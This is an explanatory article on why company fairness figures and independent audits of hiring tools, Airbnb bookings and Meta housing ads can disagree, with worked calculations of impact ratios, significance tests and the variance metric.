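# Company fairness reports and independent measurements: how to compare them when they disagree

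## Fairness metrics and the three kinds of audit

Companies use automated systems to choose who sees a job advertisement, whose application reaches a recruiter and which seller a shopper finds first. Some publish figures meant to show that these systems treat people of different races or sexes alike, but outsiders who measure the same systems often get different results. Pymetrics, a US vendor of hiring software, scored job applicants on how they played online games. Its own researchers pooled all the applications and found no racial disparity of legal concern. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analyzed the company's records one position at a time and found such disparities against Black and Asian applicants for some positions.

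Whether two conclusions like these contradict each other depends on what each side counted and whose definitions it used. Many of the terms used to work this out come from US employment law.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome. For a screening tool that usually means a recommendation to interview. The groups that matter are people who share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. Dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio:

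$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

A hypothetical employer has 300 applicants for one job. The tool recommends 120 of the 200 applicants in Group A, a selection rate of 60%, and 45 of the 100 in Group B, a rate of 45%. Group B's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

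With few applicants a ratio like that can easily be luck. Bommasani and colleagues, who followed the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, therefore asked for statistical significance as well. Their test divides the gap between two selection rates by the gap that chance would typically produce:

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

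Here *s* is a group's selection rate, *n* is its number of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate of both groups combined. A *z* of 1.96 or more means chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in twenty. In the invented example, *p̂* is 165/300, or 0.55, and *z* is 2.46, so the disparity is statistically significant. If only 40 people from group A and 20 from group B had applied, with the same selection rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.75, but *z* would be 1.10, which is too low to rule out chance.

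The opposite problem arises when a researcher tests hundreds of jobs, because some will cross 1.96 by chance. Bommasani and colleagues handled this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter threshold that holds the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs to 5%. They also excluded any position where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Such choices can change how many jobs an audit flags, but they rarely appear in a headline figure.

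A ratio below 0.8 does not establish that an employer broke the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group, whatever the intent), and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that both parts of this test are in the statute, so the EEOC cannot change them. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in its 1978 Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. An Associated Press report, WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026), confirms that the agency dropped its nearly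 50-year-old hiring guidelines but does not mention the rule by name. According to the EEOC's earlier plan, the move would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. Existing audits of hiring tools rely heavily on the 0.8 threshold, so their readers still need to understand it.

### Error rates by group

Selection rates don't measure whether the tool's decisions were correct. Error rates do. The false positive rate is the share of people unsuited to the job whom the tool recommends, and the false negative rate is the share of suited people whom it rejects. To compare errors across groups, an auditor calculates both rates separately for each group.

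Suppose that in the invented example, 120 of the 200 applicants in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B could do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants | 120 | 30 |
| Suited applicants the tool recommends | 96 | 24 |
| Unsuited applicants | 80 | 70 |
| Unsuited applicants the tool recommends | 24 | 21 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
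| Selection rate | 60% | 45% |

The tool has the same error rates in both groups but still fails the four-fifths rule. Its maker could publish the error rates, a critic could publish the impact ratio, and both would be reporting correctly on the same decisions.

Selection rates are equal when the tool recommends the same share of each group. Error rates are equal when it fails to recommend the same share of suited people in each group and recommends the same share of unsuited people in each. A tool can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates. For example, it might recommend the suited half of one group and a random half of the other. If the groups differ in their share of suited people, no tool that does better than chance can equalise both selection rates and error rates.

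Calculating error rates, unlike selection rates, also requires knowing who was actually suited. Sometimes this becomes known later. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites an audit by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica could compare errors by race because public records later showed who had faced new charges. Auditors of a hiring tool cannot check its rejections this way, because rejected applicants never get to show how well they would have done the job.

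Employers can use data on the people they did hire instead, but that data has its own problems. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, points out that performance reviews and salaries partly reflect past workplace bias. Pymetrics trained each model by comparing the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role with random profiles from its database. A "false negative" in such data is a current employee whom the model fails to recognise, not a good applicant whom it rejected. This is one reason disputes over hiring tools mostly concern selection rates.

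### Who does the measuring

Verma and colleagues divide audits into internal ones, done by an organisation's own audit team, and external ones, done by third parties such as audit firms, standards bodies, researchers and civil society groups. That division is too coarse for comparing figures. A consultancy the company hires and a university team the company cannot stop both count as external, but they differ in almost everything that affects what the public gets to read.

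In a self-audit, a company measures its own system with its own data and publishes the results on its own terms. External audits differ in who controls them. In a paid review, an outside firm or outside researchers check the system for a fee, within a scope the company has agreed to. In an independent audit, the company does not control the questions, methods or publication.

| | Self-audit | Paid review | Independent audit |
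|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The company | The company and the reviewer, by agreement | The auditor |
| What data and code the auditor sees | Anything the company holds | What the agreement allows, from documents alone to data and source code | Outputs only, in a test from outside; sometimes the company's own records |
| Whether the auditor knows protected attributes | Where the company has asked people and they answered | Where the company has the answers and shares them | From company records if it has them; otherwise the auditor invents test applicants or infers race |
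| Who pays | The company | The company | Usually a university, foundation or newsroom |
| Who can block publication | The company | Depends on the agreement | Nobody at the company, though it may keep agreed trade secrets |

A company's own staff have the best access to its system but the least obligation to disclose what they find. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders doubt the credibility of internal audits, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways and partly because the results are rarely shared outside the organisation. Self-audits can still produce findings unfavourable to the company. Amazon discovered that its résumé tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but it did not announce this, and the public learned of it a few years later from a Reuters reporter. Because companies choose which self-audits to publish, readers see a selected sample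 and cannot know what the unpublished ones found.

Paid reviews differ in what the reviewer can examine and publish. Brookings describes two from the hiring business. The consultancy ORCAA read HireVue's documents on one of its assessments but did not analyse data or test models, and HireVue released the report only under a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers from Northeastern University saw data and source code from pymetrics, examined seven models without telling the company in advance what they would do, and kept the right to publish. They were also paid through a grant that arrived before the results, which removes the most obvious way for a client to pressure a reviewer. Market pressure remains, because a firm that depends on selling audits needs the next client, and Brookings judges that this need will determine which auditors survive.

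Independent auditors do not face that pressure, but they usually get less access. The pymetrics records are an exception. Under the data use agreement, the company could not edit, restrict or veto the research, although nondisclosure terms covered its proprietary information and access expired at the end of 2025. But a company has to agree to open its files, and there is no reason to think that the companies that agree are typical.

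Legally required audits do not fit neatly into any one of the three kinds. The company typically hires the auditor, as in a paid review, but the rules specify the calculation.

### Black-box tests and paired tests

Auditors can run a black-box test without a company's cooperation, in which they send inputs to a system and record the outputs without access to its code or data. In hiring, the inputs are applications from invented people. The largest study of first-round screening at US employers used this method. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large companies between October 2019 and April 2021 and recorded which ones received a reply. The researchers knew the race and sex that each application suggested because they had written it, but they could not see whether a person or an algorithm had rejected it.

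A paired test sends two inputs that differ in only one respect and compares the outcomes. The classic version sends employers identical résumés, one with a white-sounding name and the other with a Black-sounding name. Pairs in which both applicants or neither get a call show no unequal treatment, so the evidence comes from pairs in which only one does. Suppose a tester sends 200 pairs, and only the white-sounding name gets a call in 32 of them, while only the Black-sounding name does in 18. The net difference is 14 pairs, or seven percentage points. The name is the likely cause because nothing else differed within a pair, but the gap needs the same check for chance as any other.

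That is strong evidence, but only about whether names affect the result. Real applicants from different groups also differ in other ways, such as their schools, addresses and work histories, and a tool that ignores names entirely may still reward something that one group has more of. Such a tool would pass every paired test on names but could still have an impact ratio of 0.75. For example, Pymetrics's models used gameplay data, so there was no name to swap, but disparities by race still appeared.

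### Inferred race

An auditor who works with real people needs to know each person's group, but often nobody has asked. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants their race, and 40.2% of the applicants in its records had stated it. Bommasani and colleagues used only those answers and did not try to infer the rest, noting that they did not have applicants' names to work from.

When researchers have names and addresses, they often use inferred race, an estimate based on data such as surname and postcode. The usual method starts with the racial breakdown of people with the person's surname in the census, then adjusts for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a certain postcode is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black residents of the country but only 1 of every 100,000 white residents. For someone with that surname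 in that postcode, the odds of being Black rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% probability. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

Mistakes in the group labels can distort the impact ratio. In the earlier example, the employer's selection rates were 60% and 45%. If one in five of the people the auditor places in each group really belongs to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to who got a recommendation, the measured rates become 57% and 48%. The impact ratio then rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule only because the auditor mislabelled people. If the mistakes are related to the outcome, for instance because people in mixed neighbourhoods are both harder to classify and more likely to get a recommendation, the measured ratio can be too high or too low.

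Fewer stated answers may be available in future. Federal rules have required US employers to keep records that allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, but National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EEOC planned to propose ending that requirement. In December the agency also dropped the annual report in which employers with at least 100 workers gave the race and gender of their staff. WGAU's report notes that large companies will probably keep collecting the data, partly because the 1964 Act still requires them to keep records that could be relevant to a discrimination investigation.

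### Recomputation

In a recomputation, a reviewer repeats the company's calculation using the company's data. This checks the arithmetic but not the data. It will catch a wrong formula, a spreadsheet error or a ratio with the wrong group in the denominator. Some reviewers do less than this. Brookings notes that an auditor may simply accept the statistics the company provides.

An audit that only recomputes the figure from the employer's file can miss choices made in preparing that file. Suppose the invented employer decides that 20 of the rejected applicants in group B had not finished their applications, and deletes them before handing over the file. Group B now has 80 applicants and 45 recommendations, a selection rate of about 56%, and every reviewer who recomputes the impact ratio from that file will get 0.94. The deletion may be defensible if the employer treated unfinished applications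 from group A the same way, but a reviewer who sees only the finished file cannot tell whether it did.

For a fresh measurement, the auditor collects new outcomes, as in a black-box test, or obtains the underlying records and decides whom to count. Brookings advises auditors not to assume good faith, to check supplied data for manipulation, and to examine which observations the company excluded, which categories it merged, and how it filled in missing values when cleaning the data.

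Many audits fall somewhere between the two. Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications and, like the company, found every group above 0.8, which is close to a recomputation. They then used the same records to answer a new question by analyzing each position separately. They also drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run them through 495 of its models. This produced outcomes that no one had seen before, but the researchers still relied on the company for the scores.

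## Why companies publish fairness figures, and what the reports contain

Companies rarely share their self-audits, and those that do usually have a particular reason. Airbnb, the online marketplace for short-term rentals, has had several reasons to publish booking figures by race, which it has done since 2022. Outside researchers had already run an experiment on its hosts, so readers can compare Airbnb's figures with the experiment's results.

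### Motives for publishing

Airbnb began publishing fairness figures under public pressure. Black travellers were using the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack to describe hosts who had turned them away. Fortune (2016) reported that the company hired Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office in Washington, to review the complaints. Airbnb adopted the reforms proposed in her report, *Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination and Build Inclusion* (Murphy, 2016). In 2020 it launched Project Lighthouse, which measures how guests of different races fare when they try to book. Color Of Change, an online racial justice organisation, helped develop the project. In a statement that Airbnb published with the first results, the organisation's president said it had "negotiated" Lighthouse, which suggests that Airbnb needed some persuading.

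Lawsuits are another motive. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to reduce disparities in who sees its housing ads. *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, 2026) reports that a Georgia woman is suing Airbnb and a property owner, alleging that she lost a rental because she is Black. A company that expects more such claims has a reason to show that it looks for discrimination and acts on what it finds.

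In hiring, the demand for fairness figures comes from customers. An employer that uses a screening tool can face a discrimination claim over the tool's results, so reassuring figures help a vendor sell its tool. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, searched the websites of 18 hiring-assessment vendors in April 2019. Fifteen mentioned bias, adverse impact or legal compliance, and three (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) referred to the four-fifths rule. New York City's audit law has since given employers there another reason to ask vendors for figures.

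Some companies also want to find faults and fix them. An Airbnb director told Bloomberg that "You can't fix what you can't measure" is a saying at the company (Tobin, *Blacks, Latinos Have Lower Usage of Instant Booking on Airbnb*). Airbnb's later actions fit this aim. It found that guests perceived as Black were less often eligible for instant booking, partly because many had no reviews yet, and in November 2022 it let hosts drop the review requirement.

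### Reasons to keep the figures private

The main reason not to publish is that a plaintiff can use a reported disparity in court. Raghavan and colleagues explain that even an employer that can justify its selection procedure may lose if the plaintiff points to an alternative that would have produced less disparity at little cost. A thorough self-audit might provide evidence of both, because it records the disparity and any fairer version of the tool that the company tried and rejected.

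Airbnb probably faces less legal risk from publishing than an employer does, because hosts make the decisions. *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017) noted that most legal scholars thought antidiscrimination law did not apply to many of the small landlords on the site. That may help explain why Airbnb could publish a gap that a hiring vendor's lawyers would want to keep confidential.

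Publishing fairness figures also brings bad headlines, which competitors that don't publish avoid. When the first Lighthouse figures appeared, Bove (2022) wrote in *Your ability to successfully book an Airbnb has a lot to do* that Airbnb had "admitted" to racial bias on its platform. In December 2024, the travel news site Skift wrote in *Airbnb Says It's Narrowed the Racial Gap in Booking Success Rates* that Airbnb was the only short-term rental platform it knew of that shared such data.

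Privacy is another concern, because a company must label its users by race to compare racial groups, and someone could steal or misuse the labels. Airbnb's anti-discrimination team built its whole method around protecting privacy. But a company that would rather not look for disparities can also cite privacy as a reason not to.

### What only the company can measure

The best argument for self-audits is that only the company sees all the data and can change the product. Edelman and colleagues sent Airbnb hosts enquiries from invented guests. They wanted about 10,000 responses to study smaller groups, such as Black hosts, but Airbnb shut down their accounts after about 6,400. Airbnb's own first analysis used 750,000 requests.

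Sample size is the lesser advantage. A company can also run randomised experiments on its product, which no outsider can do. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe how Airbnb's team does this. It assigns half the hosts at random to a new design, such as a booking screen without photos, and leaves the other half with the old one. It then compares the racial gap in the two halves:

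$$\text{change in gap} = (s_W - s_B)_{\text{new design}} - (s_W - s_B)_{\text{old design}}$$

Here *s* is the share of requests that hosts accept, for guests perceived as white (*W*) and as Black (*B*). Suppose hosts with the old design accept 94% and 91% respectively, and hosts with the new design accept 94% and 92%. The gap is one percentage point smaller with the new design. Because hosts were assigned to the designs at random, the design is the likely cause, provided the samples are large enough. Basu and colleagues simulated experiments with 150,000 to 600,000 requests to find out how small a change such experiments could detect.

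Measurement of this kind can also show that a company's own remedy did less than hoped. In October 2018 Airbnb announced that hosts would no longer see a guest's photo before accepting a request, which its team called its most notable product change so far. Airbnb (2022) reported in *A Six-Year Update on Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination and Build Inclusion* that the change had narrowed the gap between guests perceived as Black and guests perceived as white by less than half a percentage point, or about a fifth. Murphy told Tobin that the effect was smaller than expected. Only Airbnb could measure how much the change helped, though an outsider could have guessed that hiding photos would not be enough, because hosts still saw first names.

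### How Project Lighthouse works

Airbnb doesn't ask guests their race. It uses perceived race, the race that someone might associate with a guest's first name and profile photo, on the reasoning that discrimination depends on what the other person perceives. Basu and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. For each US guest in the analysis, Airbnb counts how many requests hosts accepted and how many they rejected.
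2. It blurs these counts until several guests share every combination, and deletes guests whose counts are too unusual to blend in. It also swaps account numbers for random ones.
3. It sends the first names and photos to an outside research partner, in an encrypted file that Airbnb itself can no longer open.
4. People at the partner, not software, record the race they perceive.
5. Airbnb joins these labels to the blurred counts. If everyone with the same counts has the same label, it changes a label at random, so that nobody can work out a guest's perceived race from the guest's booking history.

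The team considered inferring race from surnames and addresses instead but found the results too inaccurate for this purpose. Its own method also has drawbacks. Altered labels tend to make a gap look smaller, as mislabelling did in the hiring example, and blurring makes changes harder to detect. In the team's simulations, moderate blurring raised the smallest detectable change by up to 20%.

Airbnb publishes a booking success rate, the share of attempts that end in a confirmed reservation after the guest clicks "Reserve". For 2021 it drew a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from US guests. The rate was 91.4% for guests perceived as Black, 93.4% each for those perceived as Asian and as Latino/Hispanic, and 94.1% for those perceived as white. According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), by 2023 the rates had risen to 94.8% for guests perceived as Black and 96.2%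 for those perceived as white, narrowing the gap between the two groups from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4.

Airbnb correctly describes the gap as "nearly cut in half", from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023. The relative risk of failing to book fell much less. In 2021, 8.6% of attempts by guests perceived as Black failed, against 5.9% for those perceived as white, so the risk was 46% higher for guests perceived as Black. In 2023 the failure rates were 5.2% and 3.8%, and the risk was still 37% higher. Failures fell for everybody, and this alone would have narrowed the gap. If both groups' failure rates had dropped by the same proportion, the gap would have shrunk to about 1.7 points. One of the changes that Airbnb credits, displaying pending requests more prominently so that fewer go unanswered, would be expected to reduce failures for everybody.

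Outside advisers played a large part in designing Lighthouse. Civil rights and privacy groups, including the NAACP and Upturn, gave guidance. Basu and colleagues thank reviewers including the Harvard privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney and two members of ORCAA, the audit consultancy that also reviewed HireVue. Murphy stayed on as a senior adviser and wrote an approving introduction to each report. Although the advice was unusually good, Lighthouse is still a self-audit. Airbnb credits its partners with advice on method and policy, not with checking the results, and the research partner that labels the photos works under a confidentiality agreement.

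In September 2026, Airbnb's page on the project, *Fighting discrimination and making travel more open to all* (2024), still presented the December 2024 report as the latest.

### The field experiment

Edelman and colleagues created 20 guest accounts that were identical except for the name. Ten had distinctively Black names and ten had distinctively white names, with men and women in equal numbers. The researchers confirmed that the names signaled race with a separate survey, which gave people three seconds to classify each name. None of the accounts had a photo or reviews.

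Between 7 and 30 July 2015, the team sent about 6,400 messages to hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington, D.C. Each host got one message, from an account chosen at random, asking whether a listing was available on a weekend about eight weeks away. The team wrote only about listings that the site showed as free on those dates, then tracked replies for 30 days.

Hosts said yes to about 50% of the guests with white names and about 42% of those with Black names. If each group sent half the messages, the significance test from the hiring example gives a *z* of about 6.4, far above the threshold of 1.96, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The gap was about the same for cheap and expensive listings, for hosts who shared their home and those who didn't, and in diverse and less diverse neighbourhoods. It was much smaller among the 29% of hosts who had a recent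 review from a Black guest.

| | Field experiment, 2015 | Airbnb, 2021 | Airbnb, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 6,400 enquiries | 750,000 requests | Not published |
| What counts as success | The host answers yes | A confirmed reservation | A confirmed reservation |
| Success rate, white guests | 50% | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Success rate, Black guests | 42% | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 8 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
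| Ratio of success rates | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.37 |

Measured in percentage points, the gap between Black and white guests' success rates is three times as large in the experiment as in Airbnb's data. But Black guests' risk of being turned down, relative to white guests' risk, is higher in Airbnb's data because so few white guests are turned down there. All three ratios of success rates are above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, though that rule concerns hiring and does not apply to holiday rentals.

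### Why both gaps can be right

Much of the difference probably comes from Instant Book, a setting that lets guests reserve a listing without the host's approval. The experiment used only messages that a host had to answer. Airbnb's rate combines host decisions with instant bookings, and Skift (2022) called the overall figure "somewhat misleading" for this reason.

Airbnb doesn't publish separate success rates, but its 2022 report contains enough to estimate them. In 2021 guests perceived as Black made 60.7% of their requests through Instant Book, and guests perceived as white made 62.0%. Basu and colleagues put the initial acceptance rate for Instant Book at 100%. If every instant booking succeeded, then all the failures were among the requests that hosts decided, and the success rate for those is

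$$r = \frac{s - w}{1 - w}$$

where *s* is the overall success rate and *w* is the share of requests made through Instant Book. For guests perceived as Black this gives (0.914 − 0.607) / 0.393, or 78.1%. For guests perceived as white it gives (0.941 − 0.620) / 0.380, or 84.5%. The gap among requests that hosts decided was therefore about 6.4 points, not far from the experiment's 8. This is only a rough estimate, since Airbnb took the Instant Book shares from a different sample and some instant bookings may fail later.

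In the same numbers, little of the gap came from unequal use of Instant Book, and nearly all the rest came from hosts' decisions. If guests perceived as Black had used Instant Book as often as those perceived as white, their overall success rate would have been 91.7% instead of 91.4%.

Real guests also choose their hosts, whereas the experimenters assigned names to hosts at random. A Black traveller who has had a few refusals may stick to Instant Book, or to hosts with reviews from other Black guests, among whom Edelman and colleagues found little or no gap. If many travellers do this, the company's figure falls even if no host behaves better. The two studies also differ in how easily hosts could tell a guest's race. The experimenters picked names that nearly everyone reads as Black or white. Many real Black guests have names that don't signal their race, and since 2018 hosts have decided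 on requests without seeing a photo. Lighthouse still counts these guests as Black if their photo suggests it, which dilutes any effect of hosts' reactions to names.

The two outcomes also come from different stages of a booking. The experimenters asked about availability and counted only a plain yes as acceptance, which excluded the 11% of hosts who replied with questions. Airbnb starts counting when the guest clicks "Reserve", so its figures leave out anyone who writes to a host first, gets a cold answer and gives up.

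Finally, six years passed between the experiment and Airbnb's first sample, and refusals used to be much more common. Edelman and colleagues cite an analysis of about 17,000 ordinary requests from Airbnb's internal data, in which guests were rejected 49% of the time. This also suggests that bare profiles were not the only reason for the experiment's low acceptance rates. Airbnb's three-year review (2020) reports that nearly 70% of listings offered Instant Book by July 2019. But the later date may explain less of Airbnb's smaller gap than it seems to. If hiding photos closed less than half a point and this was about a fifth of the gap, then by Airbnb's measure the gap was already no more than about two and a half points when Airbnb began hiding photos. Most of the difference between 8 and 2.7 points must come from how each side measured the gap or from changes before then.

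Neither study shows whether hosts became less biased between 2015 and 2023. Measuring that change would require repeating the experiment with the same design, rather than subtracting 1.4 from 8. The studies also don't establish why hosts refuse guests. Edelman and colleagues point out that distinctively Black names can also suggest a lower social class, and their design cannot separate the effects of race and class. Airbnb's comparison doesn't hold other guest characteristics equal. For instance, guests perceived as Black had fewer reviews, and guests without reviews are less likely to book successfully. Some of the difference in reviews may itself result from past discrimination. Neither dataset includes travellers who stopped using Airbnb altogether.

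### What the reports leave out

The reports often omit denominators. Airbnb gave the total size of its 2021 sample but not the number of requests from each group. For 2023 it gave no sample size. Its 2024 report also limits the rate to "eligible" guests without defining the word, so readers can't tell who is counted.

Neither report gives a margin of error. For 2021, a reader can estimate one by guessing the group sizes. If a tenth of the 750,000 requests came from guests perceived as Black and six tenths from guests perceived as white, the gap of 2.7 points would have a margin of about 0.2 points either way, or somewhat more because some guests made several requests. The 2021 gap is therefore clearly not due to chance. The same calculation is impossible for 2023, so nobody outside the company can tell how precise its estimate is that the gap halved.

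Dropped cases are harder to spot. The Lighthouse procedure removes guests with unusual booking counts, who may well be the most frequent travellers. Fewer than 1% of US users had opted out by the 2022 report, too few to matter much. Airbnb has not published how many guests the blurring removed, how many labels it altered, or how many guests were placed in "other/unknown".

Companies also tend to leave out failed tests. Airbnb deserves credit for reporting that hiding photos had done little. In the same report, it said it would assess the effect of showing hosts a guest's initials instead of a full first name, which directly addresses the mechanism in the experiment, but the 2024 report contains no result. Hiring vendors disclosed even less. Raghavan and colleagues found that 13 of the 18 vendors they examined had nothing on their websites about whether their assessments had been validated,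 and that pymetrics offered a small case study. The researchers caution that vendors may do more than they publish.

Companies almost never publish the raw data. Airbnb's web page says the 2024 report includes "our complete data set", but the report's data are ten percentages, for five groups in two years. Without the raw data, even a misprint is hard for outsiders to resolve. Airbnb's 2022 announcement gives the success rate of guests perceived as Latino/Hispanic as 94.4%, while the full report of the same day gives 93.4%. The later report repeats 93.4%, so that figure is probably right, but readers can't recompute it. An auditor might not be able to either, because the system that Basu and colleagues describe automatically deletes the race-labelled data after 30 days.

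## Reviews by auditors the company pays

Readers have to trust Airbnb's counts, because nobody outside the company has checked them. A company that wants more credibility can pay outsiders to check its figures. Two such reviews have unusually detailed records. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked how Meta, the owner of Facebook, delivers housing ads, and computer scientists from Northeastern University examined the software of the hiring vendor pymetrics. Both teams concluded that the company they reviewed had done what it promised. The value of those conclusions depends on which promises the reviewers checked and what data they had.

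### The housing ads settlement

An advertiser on Facebook picks an audience, such as adults in a particular city, and Meta's software then decides which of those people see the ad. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its advertising system broke the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. The Department alleged, among other things, that the software relied partly on sex and race when it predicted which users would find an ad relevant, and that the people who saw a housing ad therefore differed from the audience the advertiser had picked. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the first case in which the federal government challenged algorithmic bias under the Act.

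Meta denied wrongdoing but settled immediately. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid $115,054 and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to their existing customers. It also promised to build a Variance Reduction System, software meant to make the people who see a housing ad more closely match the audience the advertiser chose. The payment was the highest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Department's web page *United States v. Meta Platforms*. That sum was trivial for a company of Meta's size, and the new system was the main part of the settlement.

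### Variance and coverage

To check whether the system works, Meta calculates two ratios for each group shown a housing ad. A group's eligible ratio is its share of the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's choices and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The calculation weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that time. A group's delivery ratio is its share of the times the housing ad appeared on a screen. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't store their race, so it uses race inferred from surname and ZIP code.

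The distance between the two sets of shares is what the settlement calls variance, which is not the statistical measure of the same name. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left| e_g - d_g \right|$$

Here *e* is the eligible ratio and *d* the delivery ratio of each group *g*. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but 40% of the ad's appearances go to men and 60% to women. The variance is (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) / 2 = 0.1, or 10%, which means a tenth of the appearances would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the sum runs over four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other.

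Coverage is the share of housing ads with a variance at or below a threshold. Meta and the Department agreed on two thresholds, 10% and 5%, and on coverage targets that rose during 2023. These are the targets for ads that appeared at least 300 times:

| | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | From 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
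| Race, variance up to 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |

For ads that appeared more than 1,000 times the targets are somewhat higher, for example 81.0% for race at the 10% threshold.

Meta can meet these targets and still deliver some ads very unevenly, because nearly a fifth of ads can exceed the 10% threshold for race by any amount. Coverage also counts ads rather than the people who see them, so an ad shown 300 times has the same weight as one shown three million times.

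Small groups have the weakest protection. Suppose Black users make up 10% of an ad's eligible audience and white users 70%, but the delivery ratios are 5% and 75%. The variance is only 5%, so the ad passes even the stricter threshold, although Black users saw it half as often as expected from their share of the audience. The impact ratio is (5/10) / (75/70), or 0.47, far below the 0.8 threshold that the four-fifths rule would set if it applied to ads.

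Variance also doesn't reflect the advertiser's choices. If a landlord advertises only in a city where nearly everyone is white, and Meta delivers the ad evenly among the people there, the variance is zero. That is reasonable for a measure of what Meta's software adds, but a reader might easily take "81% coverage" to mean that 81% of housing ads reach a fair mix of people.

### Guidehouse's recomputation

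Meta had to report its coverage every four months, and an outside reviewer had to verify it. Meta proposed Guidehouse, the Department consented, and Meta pays the fees. This review has more safeguards than most paid reviews. The settlement barred any firm that either side had already consulted in the matter, and it required disclosure of a candidate's other work for either side in the previous five years. If Meta refused to hand over information, the dispute could go to a judge. But Meta could mark information as confidential, and Guidehouse could then share it only with the government.

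Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024) covered the last four months of 2023. Meta had reported that 81.3% of ads met the 10% threshold for race, against a target of 80.1%, and Guidehouse calculated the same percentage. At the 5% threshold, both calculated 58.8%, against a target of 56.8%. Their figures differed by 0.0 percentage points across all eight targets.

That agreement was to be expected, because Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had already compiled. The calculation runs as follows:

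1. Meta draws a sample of each ad's eligible audience.
2. It infers the race of the users and adds up the impressions (appearances of the ad) for each group. It also adds random noise to the totals for race to protect privacy.
3. It gives Guidehouse the totals for each ad.
4. Guidehouse turns the totals into ratios, applies the variance formula and counts the ads below each threshold.

The last step was the only one in which Guidehouse did its own work on real ads, and it used the same formula as Meta. As with any recomputation, if Meta had drawn a skewed sample or left out some ads, Guidehouse and Meta would have reached the same wrong answer.

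Guidehouse had a right to any information necessary for the check, but it couldn't obtain records that no longer existed. Meta told the firm that, because of storage limits, data on an ad's full eligible audience exist only briefly before sampling. Guidehouse reports that user-level data for the period were "not available". Airbnb's deletion of its race-labelled data would create a similar problem for an auditor.

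### The tests on synthetic data

To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse created a million made-up users, each with a surname, a ZIP code and a sex, and assigned them to 1,000 housing ads over ten days. Meta ran these records through its own process 30 times. Because Guidehouse knew what was in the records, it could compare Meta's output with the right answer.

Meta's code passed the main tests. Its counts of users in each racial group were within 0.02% of Guidehouse's, a difference due to the privacy noise. Its samples also contained the right mix of people, with women making up 56.09% of both the invented users and Meta's samples. But the samples measured coverage less accurately. At the 5% threshold for race, true coverage was 61.3%, while Meta's samples gave 58.3% on average and Guidehouse's own random samples gave 60.7%. The error made Meta's coverage look worse than it was.

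While following up on Guidehouse's results, Meta also discovered a fault in its sampling software, which often returned too few users. The software is meant to return 6,000 users, or the whole eligible audience if that is smaller. It should raise an alert when more than 1% of a day's samples fall below 75% of the requested size. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, about 10% of samples fell below that 75% threshold, and no alert went off.

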